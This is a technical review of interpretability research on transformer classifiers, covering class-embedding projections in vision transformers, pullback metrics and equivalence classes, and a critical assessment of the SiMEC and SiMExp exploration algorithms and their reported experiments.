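In an image classifier, some directions have a known meaning. The final layer of a vision transformer holds one vector per label, and the logit of a label is the dot product of its vector with the final state of the classification token. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, apply the same vectors to every patch after every block of layers. This works because all these states have the same number of coordinates. If E is the matrix of label vectors and x the state of a patch, E · x gives one score per label. They then compute how highly the correct label ranks:

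identifiability = 1 − (number of labels with a higher score) / (number of labels).

If 50 of 1,000 labels score higher than the correct one, the identifiability is 0.95. It is 1 if the correct label comes first.

Vilas and colleagues examined seven vision transformers, using five images per class. After the last block, the correct label ranked first for 60.73 percent of patches in ViT-B/32, which cuts images into 32 × 32 pixel patches, and for 67.04 percent in ViT-B/16, which uses 16 × 16 pixel patches. Average identifiability rose with each block in all seven models. Patches on the object reached high identifiability earlier than background patches, but both had reached it by the later blocks.

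Background patches acquire the label through attention to other patches and from the object's usual setting, so a patch that scores highly for "zebra" may show only grass. When Vilas and colleagues stopped the patches of ViT-B/32 from attending to one another, the share with the correct label in first place fell from 60.73 to 0.12 percent. When they removed all object patches from the input, the share among background patches fell from 56.24 to 38.68 percent, so many still had the correct label in first place without the object. Removing the background lowered the share among object patches from 71.91 to 44.70 percent.

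In every model tested on these photographs, the share of images with at least one correctly labelled patch exceeded the model's accuracy. Vilas and colleagues infer that even misclassified images keep some information about the right class. But the comparison favours the patches, because each image has dozens of them and only one needs to be labelled correctly, while the model makes a single prediction per image.

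A vector's position does not by itself show whether the network uses it. The shares above were measured on the patch states after the last block. In six of the seven models, these states have no effect on the output because the prediction depends only on the classification token. The seventh model, which averages the patch states to make its prediction, had the lowest share, 52.09 percent. Vilas and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the hidden states. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the label vectors did, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision.

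Vilas and colleagues combined the projection with a gradient to find the patches that do matter. In each block, they computed how much the classification token would move towards the chosen label if its attention to a given patch increased. They then tested these scores by removing patches. When they removed up to 60 percent of the patches, lowest scores first, ViT-B/32 kept its accuracy and sometimes improved.

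### Steps, neighbours and decoding

Steps of equal length can have very different effects on the output. From (1, 1, 1) in the small example network, a step of length 0.5 along x1 raises z by 1, and the same step along x2 raises it by 0.5. A step of the same length that raises x2 and lowers x3 by equal amounts lowers z by only 0.125. The pullback metric accounts for these differences by measuring distance through the output. The same mismatch between distance and effect occurs on a larger scale with images. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* gives examples of visually indistinguishable images with very different final embeddings and different labels.

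Steps of the same length also pass different numbers of tokens depending on where they start. Around "#", where the local dimension is 53, increasing the radius by 10 percent takes in about 156 times as many tokens, while elsewhere the same increase might add none. The fixed-radius balls used by La Malfa and colleagues therefore allow many substitutions for one word and none for another, while their neighbour boxes adapt to the local density.

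The same crowding makes the nearest token an unreliable decoding, because many others may be almost as near. The result can also depend on what "nearest" means. Suppose an exploration ends at (3, 0.6) in the four-token vocabulary:

| Rule | Chosen token |
|---|---|
| Smallest straight-line distance | D = (3, 0) |
| Largest cosine | A = (4, 1) |
| Largest dot product | C = (5, 0) |
| Largest cosine after subtracting the mean | D = (3, 0) |

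Gao and colleagues' translation model scores possible next words by the dot product, a rule that favours long vectors. None of the four rules depends on the classifier under study.

Limiting the search region does little to prevent unreadable points. Benfenati and colleagues keep their embeddings inside a box computed from the embedding layer's weights, which they acknowledge is larger than the range of real embeddings. If the real embeddings spanned half the box's width in each of 768 dimensions, the smaller box around them would fill less than 10⁻²³¹ of the larger one's volume, and most of that smaller box would still be far from any token.

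## Equivalence classes and the algorithms that follow them

Under the pullback metric, a step that leaves the output unchanged has length zero, and a path made only of such steps stays inside one equivalence class. Benfenati and colleagues base two algorithms for transformers on this, one that stays in the class of the original input and one that leaves it.

### Measuring a step by its effect

A small step v from the input x changes the output by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian at x. If we measure distance between outputs in a straight line, the length of this change is

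‖Jv‖ = √(vᵀ Jᵀ J v).

The matrix g = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. It has one row and one column for each input number, and it varies from point to point because J does.

Take the probability p as the output of the small example network. At (1, 1, 1) its gradient is 0.105 · (2, 1, 1), so the metric is

g = 0.011 ·
| 4 2 2 |
| 2 1 1 |
| 2 1 1 |

An eigenvector of g is a direction v for which gv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. If v has length 1, λ is the squared length of the change in output per unit step along v. Here the direction (2, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.066, so a small step in that direction changes p by about 0.257 times the step's length. The directions (0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) have eigenvalue zero, so they and all their combinations are null directions.

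### Null curves

We find the length of a curve under this metric by adding up the lengths of its small steps. The result is a pseudolength, because a curve between two different points can have length zero. Such a curve is called a null curve, and the output stays constant along it.

In the example network, p stays at 0.881 as long as z stays at 2. The equivalence class of (1, 1, 1) is therefore the surface

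2·x1 + x2·x3 = 3.

The surface contains (0, 3, 1) and (1.5, 0, 7), for example. It is in one piece, since we can choose x2 and x3 freely and then set x1 = (3 − x2·x3)/2. At every point, the surface is tangent to the two null directions. These directions change from point to point, so the surface is curved and an algorithm has to recompute the directions after every step.

### The propositions and their assumptions

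*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022), by Benfenati and Marta, laid the theoretical foundations. Benfenati and colleagues restate the main results, with proofs, in the supplement to their 2024 preprint. In words, the five propositions are:

1. A curve has the same pseudolength in the input space, in every later layer and at the output.
2. Two points in the same equivalence class have the same output.
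3. Two points have pseudodistance zero exactly when a path with constant output joins them. The pseudodistance is the greatest lower bound on the pseudolengths of all curves between them.
4. The equivalence classes together form a smooth space with as many dimensions as the set of possible outputs.
5. Each class is a connected, smooth surface whose tangent directions are the null directions.

In the proofs, a network is a chain of smooth maps between spaces. Each space must be open and connected, and each layer must have the form F(Ax + b), where the weight matrix A has full rank and F is smooth with a smooth inverse. Full rank means that A has as many linearly independent rows and columns as its shape allows. The full-rank condition is mild because the matrices that violate it form a set of measure zero.

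Transformers do not fit the rest of this description exactly. Benfenati and colleagues argue that they qualify because their modules are smooth, but having a smooth inverse is a stronger requirement than smoothness. BERT's activation function, GELU, falls to about −0.17 before it rises, so it has no inverse. The 2025 version also assumes that every layer is a submersion, meaning its output can vary in all directions of the next space. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot be a submersion, and BERT's layers widen each token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers before narrowing it again.

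The preprint allows layers to widen, but then the number of null directions can vary from point to point. For example, in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, Benfenati and Marta trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five units and one output to compute exp(x² + y² − 2). Its equivalence classes were approximately circles. A smooth function that is constant along a closed curve must reach a maximum or minimum somewhere inside it. The gradient there is zero, so both input directions are null, although the equivalence class of that point may be a single point.

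The third proposition also needs more than smoothness. The function (1 − x²)·eʸ is zero on the lines x = 1 and x = −1. A path along either line has zero pseudolength, and the pseudolength of a straight crossing between them approaches zero as y decreases. The pseudodistance between the lines is therefore zero, but no path with constant output joins them, so an algorithm that follows null curves never crosses from one to the other.

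In practice, it is enough that J has the same rank at all points near x. A standard theorem of calculus then guarantees that the inputs near x with the same output form a smooth surface along the null directions. The example network meets this condition everywhere because its gradient (2, x3, x2) is never zero.

### SiMEC and SiMExp

SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class) explores the class of an input. In the 2025 version it runs as follows:

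1. Choose the network, the starting embeddings x and the number of steps K.
2. Run the network on x and fix the metric at its output, here straight-line distance.
3. Compute the pullback metric g at x.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of g, and collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.
5. Pick one of them, v, at random.
6. Compute the step length δ from the eigenvalues.
7. Replace x by x + δv, and return to line 2 until K steps are complete.
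8. Move the result into the feasible region, a box of permitted embeddings.

SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploration) differs only in lines 4 and 5, where it picks from the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. It does not aim for a particular label. The example network has one such eigenvector, (2, 1, 1) scaled to length 1, and its negative is equally valid. From (1, 1, 1), a step of length 1 along this eigenvector raises p to 0.990, while a step of the same length in the opposite direction lowers p to 0.430 and changes the label to "no".

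Software that computes eigenvectors may return them with either sign, so a walk can turn back on itself. The algorithms in Benfenati and Marta's second paper compare each direction with the previous one and reverse it if the two point in opposite directions. The listings for transformers omit this check.

The second paper also combines the algorithms to find the inputs that produce a range of outputs. If a classifier gives a point a probability of 0.92, one might want to find the whole surrounding region where the probability is between 0.90 and 0.94. SiMEC traces one equivalence class, SiMExp takes a small step to the next, and the two alternate until they reach the ends of the range. The experiments with this method used networks with only two inputs, where each equivalence class is a curve.

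### The length of a step

Each straight step along a curved surface introduces an error. In the example network, (0, x2, −x3) is a null direction at every point. One long step along it goes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1.5, 0.5). Ten short steps, each multiplying x2 by 1.05 and x3 by 0.95, go about as far with much less error.

| Walk | End point | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.881 |
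| 1 step, factors 1.5 and 0.5 | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 0.852 |
| 10 steps, factors 1.05 and 0.95 | (1, 1.629, 0.599) | 1.975 | 0.878 |
| 100 steps, factors 1.005 and 0.995 | (1, 1.647, 0.606) | 1.998 | 0.881 |

Dividing the step length by ten and taking ten times as many steps reduces the error in z to about a tenth.

These errors can accumulate in one direction. On a circle, a step of length δ along the tangent always lands outside and raises the squared radius by δ². In their circle example, Benfenati and Marta started at (0.25, 0.25), where the squared radius is 0.125. With δ = 0.05, the path soon left the true curve. If the curves were perfect circles, their 150 steps would have raised the squared radius to 0.5, doubling the radius. With δ = 0.000002 and 1.5 million steps, the errors in the network's output stayed below one millionth.

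For transformers, Benfenati and colleagues set the step length to

δ = η · √(smallest nonzero |λ| / largest |λ|),

with η = 1 or 10 in their experiments. The fraction is the inverse of the condition number, which measures how unequal the nonzero eigenvalues are. If they run from 0.00001 to 0.1, δ is 0.01 for η = 1. But nothing in the formula measures how sharply the class curves. A classifier with two labels has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so δ always equals η. For the example network and η = 1, a step along (0, 1, −1) lowers p from 0.881 to 0.818. For η = 10, it brings p almost to zero, and SiMEC has changed the label it was meant to preserve.

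The 2024 preprint, still in circulation, gives different step lengths of 1/√λ for SiMEC and 2/√λ for SiMExp, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. Because of saturation, these steps become very long when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. In the example network, the SiMEC step would be 3.9 at (1, 1, 1) and more than 165 at (3, 1, 1), where p is 0.998. The 2025 conference text, available in the Politecnico di Torino's repository, is therefore the better version to implement.

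Drift is easy to detect by running the network at the new point and comparing outputs, and easy to correct with a short step along the gradient back towards the original output. At (1, 1.5, 0.5), z is 0.25 too low and its gradient is (2, 0.5, 1.5). Adding 0.25/6.5 times the gradient, where 6.5 is the gradient's squared length, gives (1.077, 1.519, 0.558) and brings z to 2.001. Numerical analysts routinely add such corrections when they trace curves, but neither SiMEC listing includes one.

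### Staying within bounds

The feasible region has an upper and a lower bound for each coordinate of an embedding. If every input feature lies between 0 and 1, the upper bound for coordinate i is

(sum of the positive embedding weights for i) + (largest position value for i).

The lower bound uses the negative weights and the smallest position value. These bounds are reasonable for images, because a patch could have white pixels wherever the weight is positive and black pixels elsewhere, which gives the highest possible value in one coordinate. However, there may be no patch that reaches all the bounds at once.

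For text the bound is much looser. A token's one-hot vector contains a single 1, so each coordinate of a real embedding uses only one weight, whereas the bound adds up all the positive weights. If half of BERT's 30,522 tokens had positive weights averaging 0.04 in some coordinate, the formula would allow a value of about 610, so the box hardly restricts a walk through text embeddings.

Moving a point into the box can also take it out of its equivalence class. If x2 may not exceed 1.5, for example, cutting the end point of the ten-step walk back from 1.629 to 1.5 lowers p from 0.878 to 0.870. The listings make this correction once, after the last step, but the accompanying text places it at the end of each iteration. The two versions can produce different walks, because correcting after every step adds repeated errors, while correcting only at the end lets the walk spend many steps outside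 the box. Stopping at the boundary, as in Benfenati and Marta's second paper, avoids the error but ends the search.

### Turning embeddings back into inputs

The interpretation step decodes each set of embeddings from the walk, takes the patches or tokens at the positions that were free to change, and inserts them into the original image or text. The rest of the input stays as it was, so decoding errors there don't affect the result.

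Benfenati and colleagues decode embeddings into images by running the embedding layer backwards. A text classifier built on BERT has no layers that predict missing words, so they borrow the intermediate and final layers of a word-predicting BERT with the same number of layers and the same embedding size. Equal sizes make the calculation possible, but they don't ensure that a given vector means the same thing in both models. A shared meaning is more likely if both models started from the same pretrained weights.

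The word-predicting model's output at a changed position depends on the surrounding words as well as the changed embedding, so a decoded word may partly reflect what usually fits there.

### How many directions are null

A classifier with C labels has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. The 20-token BERT text with three labels has at most two, although its input contains 15,360 numbers. A random step of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.011 in the two directions that can affect the output, so even a random direction is almost null. Keeping the probabilities nearly constant over a short distance is therefore not difficult, and random noise of the same length is a useful comparison for SiMEC.

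The count changes when the network predicts a missing word, because it then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. BERT computes these 30,522 probabilities from a single state of 768 numbers, so at most 768 eigenvalues can differ from zero. If all 20 tokens may change, at least 14,592 null directions remain. Changing only one token leaves 768 input dimensions, so counting dimensions guarantees almost no null directions.

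This case may arise in the text experiments, where Benfenati and colleagues changed only the token with the highest attribution score and one of their two BERT models predicted missing words. The listing does not specify whether that model's output is the full vocabulary or a shorter list of words. With the full vocabulary, SiMEC may have to follow directions with very small eigenvalues instead of exact null directions. It would then explore inputs with nearly equal outputs, which may be just as useful for an explanation but do not form an equivalence class in the sense of the propositions.

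### What counts as zero

Computers rarely return an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Rounding can make some eigenvalues slightly negative, although a squared length cannot be negative. Benfenati and Marta's second paper therefore tracks the energy of a curve, which adds up squared lengths, to avoid taking the square root of a negative number. It describes an eigenvalue as zero for the computer if its absolute value is below machine epsilon, the relative precision of the computer's arithmetic. The listings for transformers give no threshold.

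A fixed threshold fails when the network is very certain. At (4.5, 1, 1), the example network has p = 0.9999, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is about 9 × 10⁻⁸. If the threshold were machine epsilon in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, it would be about 12 × 10⁻⁸, and every direction would count as null, including x1, which has the largest effect on the score. A threshold set as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue would avoid this.

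Forming JᵀJ also squares the ratios between the sensitivities of different directions, so in single precision, a direction about 3,000 times less sensitive than the most sensitive one is lost in rounding error. A singular value decomposition of J gives the same directions without the squaring. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* uses this decomposition for its image models.

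The threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero affects both algorithms. If it is too high, SiMEC may follow directions that change the output. If it is too low, SiMExp may pick directions whose eigenvalues are nonzero only because of rounding, and these barely change the output. The smallest eigenvalue above the threshold then also comes from rounding, and because the formula for δ uses it, both algorithms take smaller steps.

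### Smooth directions and random walks

Benfenati and colleagues state that the null eigenvectors depend smoothly on the input, and describe SiMEC as solving the differential equation γ′ = v, where the curve γ always moves in the direction v. This works with a single null direction, once the eigenvectors' signs agree. With thousands of null directions, the eigenvectors are not unique. For the example network at (1, 1, 1), the pair (0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) spans the null directions, but so does the pair (1, −2, 0) and (2, 1, −5). Software may return one pair at this point and a very different pair at a point nearby.

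Where the rank is constant, the set of null directions as a whole varies smoothly. Individual directions can also be chosen to vary smoothly, but an eigenvalue routine won't necessarily choose them that way. SiMEC remains valid because it can follow any null direction. However, choosing a new one at random at each step produces a random walk instead of one smooth curve. After 1,000 steps in unrelated directions, the walk is typically only about 32 step lengths from its starting point.

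*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) uses random walks for classes of more than one dimension. It also extends the theory to convolutional, residual and recursive networks and to activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. Between kinks, a ReLU network's logits are linear functions of the input, so its equivalence classes consist of flat pieces. A null step therefore introduces no error until it crosses into the next piece.

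### Avoiding the cubic cost

Finding all the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix takes a number of operations proportional to n³, and Benfenati and colleagues give the same complexity for both algorithms. For 15,360 input numbers, n³ is about 3.6 trillion, and the matrix has 236 million entries.

With few outputs, this work is unnecessary. The small matrix JJᵀ has one row and one column per output, and its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of JᵀJ. If JJᵀu = λu, then

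JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = Jᵀ(JJᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu),

so Jᵀu is the corresponding eigenvector of the large matrix. With three labels, JJᵀ is a 3 × 3 matrix, and computing its entries takes about 138,000 multiplications. SiMExp needs nothing more than these eigenvectors. SiMEC can draw a random vector and subtract its components along them, which leaves a random null direction. Neither algorithm has to list the other 15,358 eigenvectors.

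The saving disappears when the output covers the whole vocabulary and only one token may change, because JᵀJ is then the smaller matrix. For larger models, Benfenati and colleagues plan to use partial decompositions, which compute only some eigenvectors.

The preprint also uses the metric for attribution, scoring each token or patch by the largest eigenvalue associated with its embedding. If each input of the example network is its own token, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are 0.044, 0.011 and 0.011, the squares of the derivatives of p. Papernot and colleagues' rule gave the same scores for "yes". This use of the metric therefore amounts to a gradient map and also suffers from saturation.

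### Fisher information

Straight-line distance treats a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 like a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, although the former doubles the probability. Fisher information, a measure from statistics of how sharply a probability distribution responds to a change, weights them differently. Applied to the inputs of a classifier, it gives the matrix

D = Σ_k (1/p_k) · ∇p_k ∇p_kᵀ.

*Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024), by Tron and Fioresi, calls D the data information matrix. Like JᵀJ, D is a pullback metric, but it uses a different measure of distance at the output. Dividing by positive probabilities cannot turn a nonzero change into zero, so D has the same null directions as JᵀJ. Using D instead of JᵀJ therefore affects SiMExp's directions and step length, but not the equivalence classes.

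Fisher information also works better where the network's predictions are highly confident. Between (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1), the nonzero eigenvalue of JᵀJ in the example network falls by a factor of about 1,800, and that of D by a factor of about 43. At (4.5, 1, 1), the eigenvalue of JᵀJ would be indistinguishable from zero at machine precision, while that of D is 0.0007.

Grementieri and Fioresi studied this geometry in *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021). They divide the input space into leaves, surfaces that fill it without crossing, like the pages of a book. Each leaf runs along the directions that change the output, at right angles to the null directions. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten labels, a leaf has 9 dimensions and the other 775 directions are null. They started from a digit and followed the null directions across the leaves. At every step they projected the same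 random vector onto the null directions, so the walk moved steadily away from the start. They speculate that the amount of noise is constant on each leaf and that all valid images lie on the leaf without noise, the data leaf.

*Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (Tron, Couëllan and Puechmorel, 2022) studies the other set of leaves, which follow the null directions. Moving along one of these leaves does not change the output, so the leaves correspond to equivalence classes.

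Where the rank is constant, null directions always fit together into surfaces, because those surfaces are sets of equal output. The directions that change the output may not fit together, because two of them can twist around each other from point to point so that no surface follows both. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) gives a theorem that surfaces following these directions, called data leaves, exist at smooth points for certain classifiers, provided the rank is constant. They exist for ReLU networks because the logits are linear between kinks, so the directions that change the output are the same throughout each linear piece. Transformers with GELU have no such pieces, so a data leaf may not exist for them even where the equivalence classes do.

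### Describing sentences with a learned encoder

Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, use a related matrix to describe sentences instead of exploring inputs. They take each token's 768 numbers from BERT's ninth layer and train a separate network, the encoder, to compress them into 64 numbers from which a simple formula can rebuild the original. They then compute JJᵀ for the encoder at each token. They call this 64 × 64 matrix a pullback metric but acknowledge that this is an abuse of language. The true pullback is JᵀJ, but their method needs an invertible matrix, and JᵀJ has null directions and so cannot be inverted. They add a small constant to the diagonal of JJᵀ and invert the result.

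The method averages each sentence's token matrices using a mean suited to such matrices, which compares them by ratios instead of differences. A linear classifier then uses the average to predict a property of the sentence, such as whether it is grammatical. On three collections of sentences, this did better than averaging the embeddings. On a fourth, designed to remove clues in the wording, it performed at chance, as it should.

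An encoder with random weights already beat ordinary averaging. Training added 1.7 to 2.2 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Konior and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from the averaging method. The larger number of features may also contribute, since a symmetric 64 × 64 matrix has 2,080 independent entries and an averaged embedding has 768.

The null directions of this encoder are changes to a token that leave its 64 numbers unchanged. These changes may still affect BERT, so they do not show which inputs are equivalent for BERT.

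## What exploring equivalence classes has shown

SiMEC is meant to keep a transformer's output constant over many steps, and SiMExp is meant to change it. Benfenati and colleagues tested both algorithms on four datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs | Model | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Vision Transformer | All patches |
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs in ten classes | Vision Transformer | All patches |
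| WinoBias | Sentences for studying gender bias | BERT, predicting a missing word | One token |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Comments that are neutral, offensive or hate speech | BERT, fine-tuned to classify them | One token |

They trained the image models themselves and used pretrained models for text. In each text, they changed the token with the highest attribution score. Each run took 1,000 steps, with the step length multiplied by η = 1 or η = 10.

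### Probabilities and rankings

The average probabilities at the end of the runs were:

| Dataset | SiMEC: original label | SiMExp: original label | SiMExp: most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.825 |
| WinoBias | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0.586 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0.833 |

With SiMEC, the original label kept its average probability and stayed the most probable. This does not show that each run stayed in its equivalence class, because individual runs can drift up and down while the average stays flat. With SiMExp, the original label lost probability on all four datasets. On the hate speech data, the network was still confident at the end, but often in a different label. If the network was equally confident whether or not the label had changed, about half of the hate speech runs and about one in six CIFAR10 runs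 ended with a new label.

Benfenati and colleagues also counted ranking changes. If "dog" overtakes "cat" in the list of probabilities, that is one change. The averages per 1,000 steps, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Dataset | SiMEC, η = 1 | SiMEC, η = 10 | SiMExp, η = 1 | SiMExp, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 (0.18) | 0.07 (0.25) | 1.31 (1.64) | 11.91 (11.87) |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 0.12 (0.33) | 2.60 (3.35) | 18.70 (15.90) |
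| WinoBias | 0 | 0 | 0.13 (0.33) | 3.25 (2.41) |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (0.89) | 3.64 (3.43) |

The 0.12 for SiMEC on CIFAR10 and its standard deviation are consistent with 12 percent of the runs having a single ranking change and the rest having none. Longer steps therefore cause only slight drift, which is expected when taking straight steps along a curved surface.

The 18.70 for SiMExp is less striking than it looks because most of the 45 pairs formed by ten labels consist of two labels with tiny probabilities, which can change places without affecting the prediction. Three labels form only three pairs, so the average of 3.64 on the hate speech data means that in some runs the same two labels changed places more than once. This could happen if SiMExp sometimes retraces its path, since the listing doesn't fix the sign of an eigenvector.

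A constant ranking is also a loose test of SiMEC, because the top probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.60 without any label overtaking another. The WinoBias zeros may simply be due to short steps. A model that predicts words can have hundreds of nonzero eigenvalues, and when some are extremely small, the step-length formula gives very short steps. When η was 1, SiMExp also hardly changed the rankings on WinoBias.

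SiMExp explored a larger region than SiMEC. Benfenati and colleagues reduced the embeddings to their main axes of variation, drew a box around the points of each walk, and found that the SiMExp boxes had about ten times the volume. They conjecture that SiMExp moves in a privileged direction. The number of available directions may be enough to explain the difference in volume. On CIFAR10, SiMExp chooses among at most nine directions at each step, so its steps can add up, while SiMEC chooses among thousands, so its steps are mostly at right angles to one another.

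On an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, each step took 0.050 seconds per patch for MNIST, 0.126 seconds per patch for CIFAR10, and about 0.3 seconds per token for both text datasets. Exploring one token for 1,000 steps therefore takes about five minutes. If a CIFAR10 photograph were cut into 64 patches, exploring all of them for 1,000 steps each would take more than two hours.

### The gradient baseline

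For comparison, Benfenati and colleagues moved the embeddings by

±δ · ∇N(x) + ε,

where ∇N is the gradient of the network and ε is a small random vector at right angles to it. The plus sign is for keeping the label and the minus sign for leaving it. They used the same number of steps and the same average δ, and concluded that SiMEC and SiMExp were significantly more effective. In SiMExp, they write, the probabilities of the original label and the most probable label diverge, while in the baseline they remain close.

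The paper's figure contradicts the second part of that claim. In three of its ten baseline panels, the original label ends between 0.35 and 0.56 and the most probable label between 0.94 and 0.98. The gap between the two labels is at least 0.42 in each of these panels, while SiMExp's widest gap is 0.39, on the hate speech data. The baseline can therefore move the prediction away from the original label by at least as wide a margin as SiMExp does.

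The baseline is a poor comparison for testing whether SiMEC stays within an equivalence class, because it moves up the gradient to raise a label's probability, while SiMEC is supposed to hold that probability constant. The baseline's formula also does not scale the gradient to length 1, so equal values of δ need not give steps of equal length. A better test would compare SiMEC with random noise of the same length as its steps. With only ten labels, almost any direction is nearly null, so noise might keep the probabilities nearly as steady as SiMEC does. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the eigenvectors contribute.

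### What the decoded inputs look like

An explanation needs inputs that people can look at. In one example, Benfenati and colleagues explored a CIFAR10 photograph of a cat. After 750 steps, the decoded images from both algorithms still looked like a cat, but the network classified the SiMExp image as a dog. That image is an adversarial example by the definitions used for counterfactuals. None of the ten probabilities rose much above 0.4, so the network's confidence was low from the start.

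In another example, the network labelled an insulting comment offensive. After 760 steps of SiMEC, the decoded sentence was identical to the original. SiMExp replaced "mother" with a full stop and the second half of "swine" with "die", and the network labelled the changed comment hate speech. The word "die" makes the new label understandable, but the sentence is no longer grammatical.

These examples are typical in how much the decoded output changed. From one step to the next, decoded pixels and tokens changed by 0.0022 on average for SiMEC and by 0.083 for SiMExp. Benfenati and colleagues take this as evidence of diverse outputs, especially for SiMExp, but the SiMEC figure suggests that its outputs are not diverse. Using SiMEC to look for other inputs that the network treats like this comment returns the same comment.

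The small changes also affect the test of whether decoded inputs are reliable. Benfenati and colleagues compared the probabilities for the changed embeddings with those for the decoded input using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between labels, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If all labels are 1 apart, moving 5 percent of the probability gives a distance of 0.05. The median distance was 0.0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp.

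SiMEC can score a distance of zero without producing any alternative inputs. It keeps the probabilities of the embeddings at their original values, and an unchanged sentence has those same probabilities, so the distance is zero, up to numerical drift, whenever the decoder returns the original input. The zero is therefore weak support for Benfenati and colleagues' conclusion that SiMEC generates reliable alternative input data. The 0.049 for SiMExp is more informative because its decoded inputs do change.

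In some SiMExp runs, the network predicted one label for the embeddings and another for the decoded input. Of these disagreements, 10.9 percent later disappeared, after about 291 steps on average. Longer walks might resolve more of them, as Benfenati and colleagues suggest, but almost nine in ten did not disappear during the experiment. The correlation they cite in support, between the top probabilities before and after decoding, was 0.32, with an average p-value of 0.08.

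In earlier experiments, reported in the 2024 preprint, Benfenati and colleagues decoded text more freely, using the five most probable tokens at each changed position to produce five new sentences per step. They tested the hate speech classifier on eight sentences written by ChatGPT. Even some sentences from SiMEC walks changed the predicted label, so a wider choice of tokens produces more variety but can lead out of the equivalence class. For eight sentences with a missing word, SiMExp found no replacements that lowered the probability of the original prediction without changing the prediction.

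### Speed and word scores in the preprint

The preprint also compares SiMEC with trial and error on MNIST. Trial and error adds a partly random vector to the image and reverses direction if the label changes. On average, 1,000 steps of SiMEC took about 339 seconds on an NVIDIA A100. In that time, trial and error could produce up to 36,000 images. Many were a single shade of grey or pure noise, and after Benfenati and colleagues removed images whose pixels hardly varied, an average of 19 remained. All 1,000 SiMEC images passed the same filter.

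The filter is biased towards SiMEC. It removes plain grey images but not noise, which varies a great deal, and an image that barely differs from the original digit passes automatically. The 1,000 SiMEC images are successive steps of one walk, so they are not separate discoveries. Trial and error also checked only the label. A fairer count would include only images that differ from each other by some minimum amount and have nearly the same probabilities as the original.

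Another test scored words by the eigenvalues of the pullback metric and compared the scores with human judgements. HateXplain is a collection of 20,147 sentences in which annotators marked the words that supported their choice of label. Benfenati and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the scores for each sentence and the annotators' marks:

| Method | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
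|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the pullback metric | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| Relevancy, which combines attention and gradients | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout, which combines the attention of all layers | 0.583 | 0.318 |

They write that this proves their method more effective. Whether a gap of 0.007 exceeds sampling error depends on the number of sentences n. If we treat the two averages as independent, the standard error of their difference is

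√(0.302² + 0.315²) / √n = 0.436 / √n.

The standard error is 0.010 for the 1,924 sentences of the test set, so the gap is 0.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. For all 20,147 sentences, the standard error is 0.003 and the gap is 2.3 standard errors. The preprint does not state which sentence count applies. Both methods scored the same sentences, so comparing them sentence by sentence would probably give a smaller error, but that requires the individual scores. The lead over Attention Rollout is about 12 standard errors even with 1,924 sentences, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

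The similarities are easy to overrate because the cosine of two lists without negative numbers is never below zero. For example, if annotators marked 5 words out of 20, a method that gave every word the same score would reach 0.5. The annotators' marks also show which words matter to people, and the classifier may use different ones.

The group that developed the algorithms ran all of these experiments. Work from 2026 uses the same geometry for other purposes. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* builds its framework on the pullback metric, and Konior and colleagues use a related matrix to describe sentences.

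### Matching the embedding of another image

SiMEC starts from an input and takes short random steps, so it is unlikely to reach anything very different. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures*, by Salman, Shams and Liu, chooses the destination in advance. The method starts from one image, x₀, and changes it by Δx until its final embedding matches that of a target image, x_t. The quantity to minimise is

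L = ½ · ‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_t)‖²,

where f turns an image into its embedding. The gradient of L is

Jᵀ · (f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_t)).

The bracket is the remaining difference between the embeddings, and the transposed Jacobian translates it into a change of pixels.

The example network computes its score z from two quantities, x1 and x2·x3, which serve here as its embedding. The input (1, 1, 1) has the embedding (1, 1), and the target (0, 3, 1) has the embedding (0, 3). The gradient at the start is (1, −2, −2), so the search lowers x1 and raises x2 and x3 equally. It ends near (0, 1.73, 1.73), a different input from the target with the same embedding. The starting input and the target already had the same score, z = 2, and therefore the same probability, but their embeddings differed.

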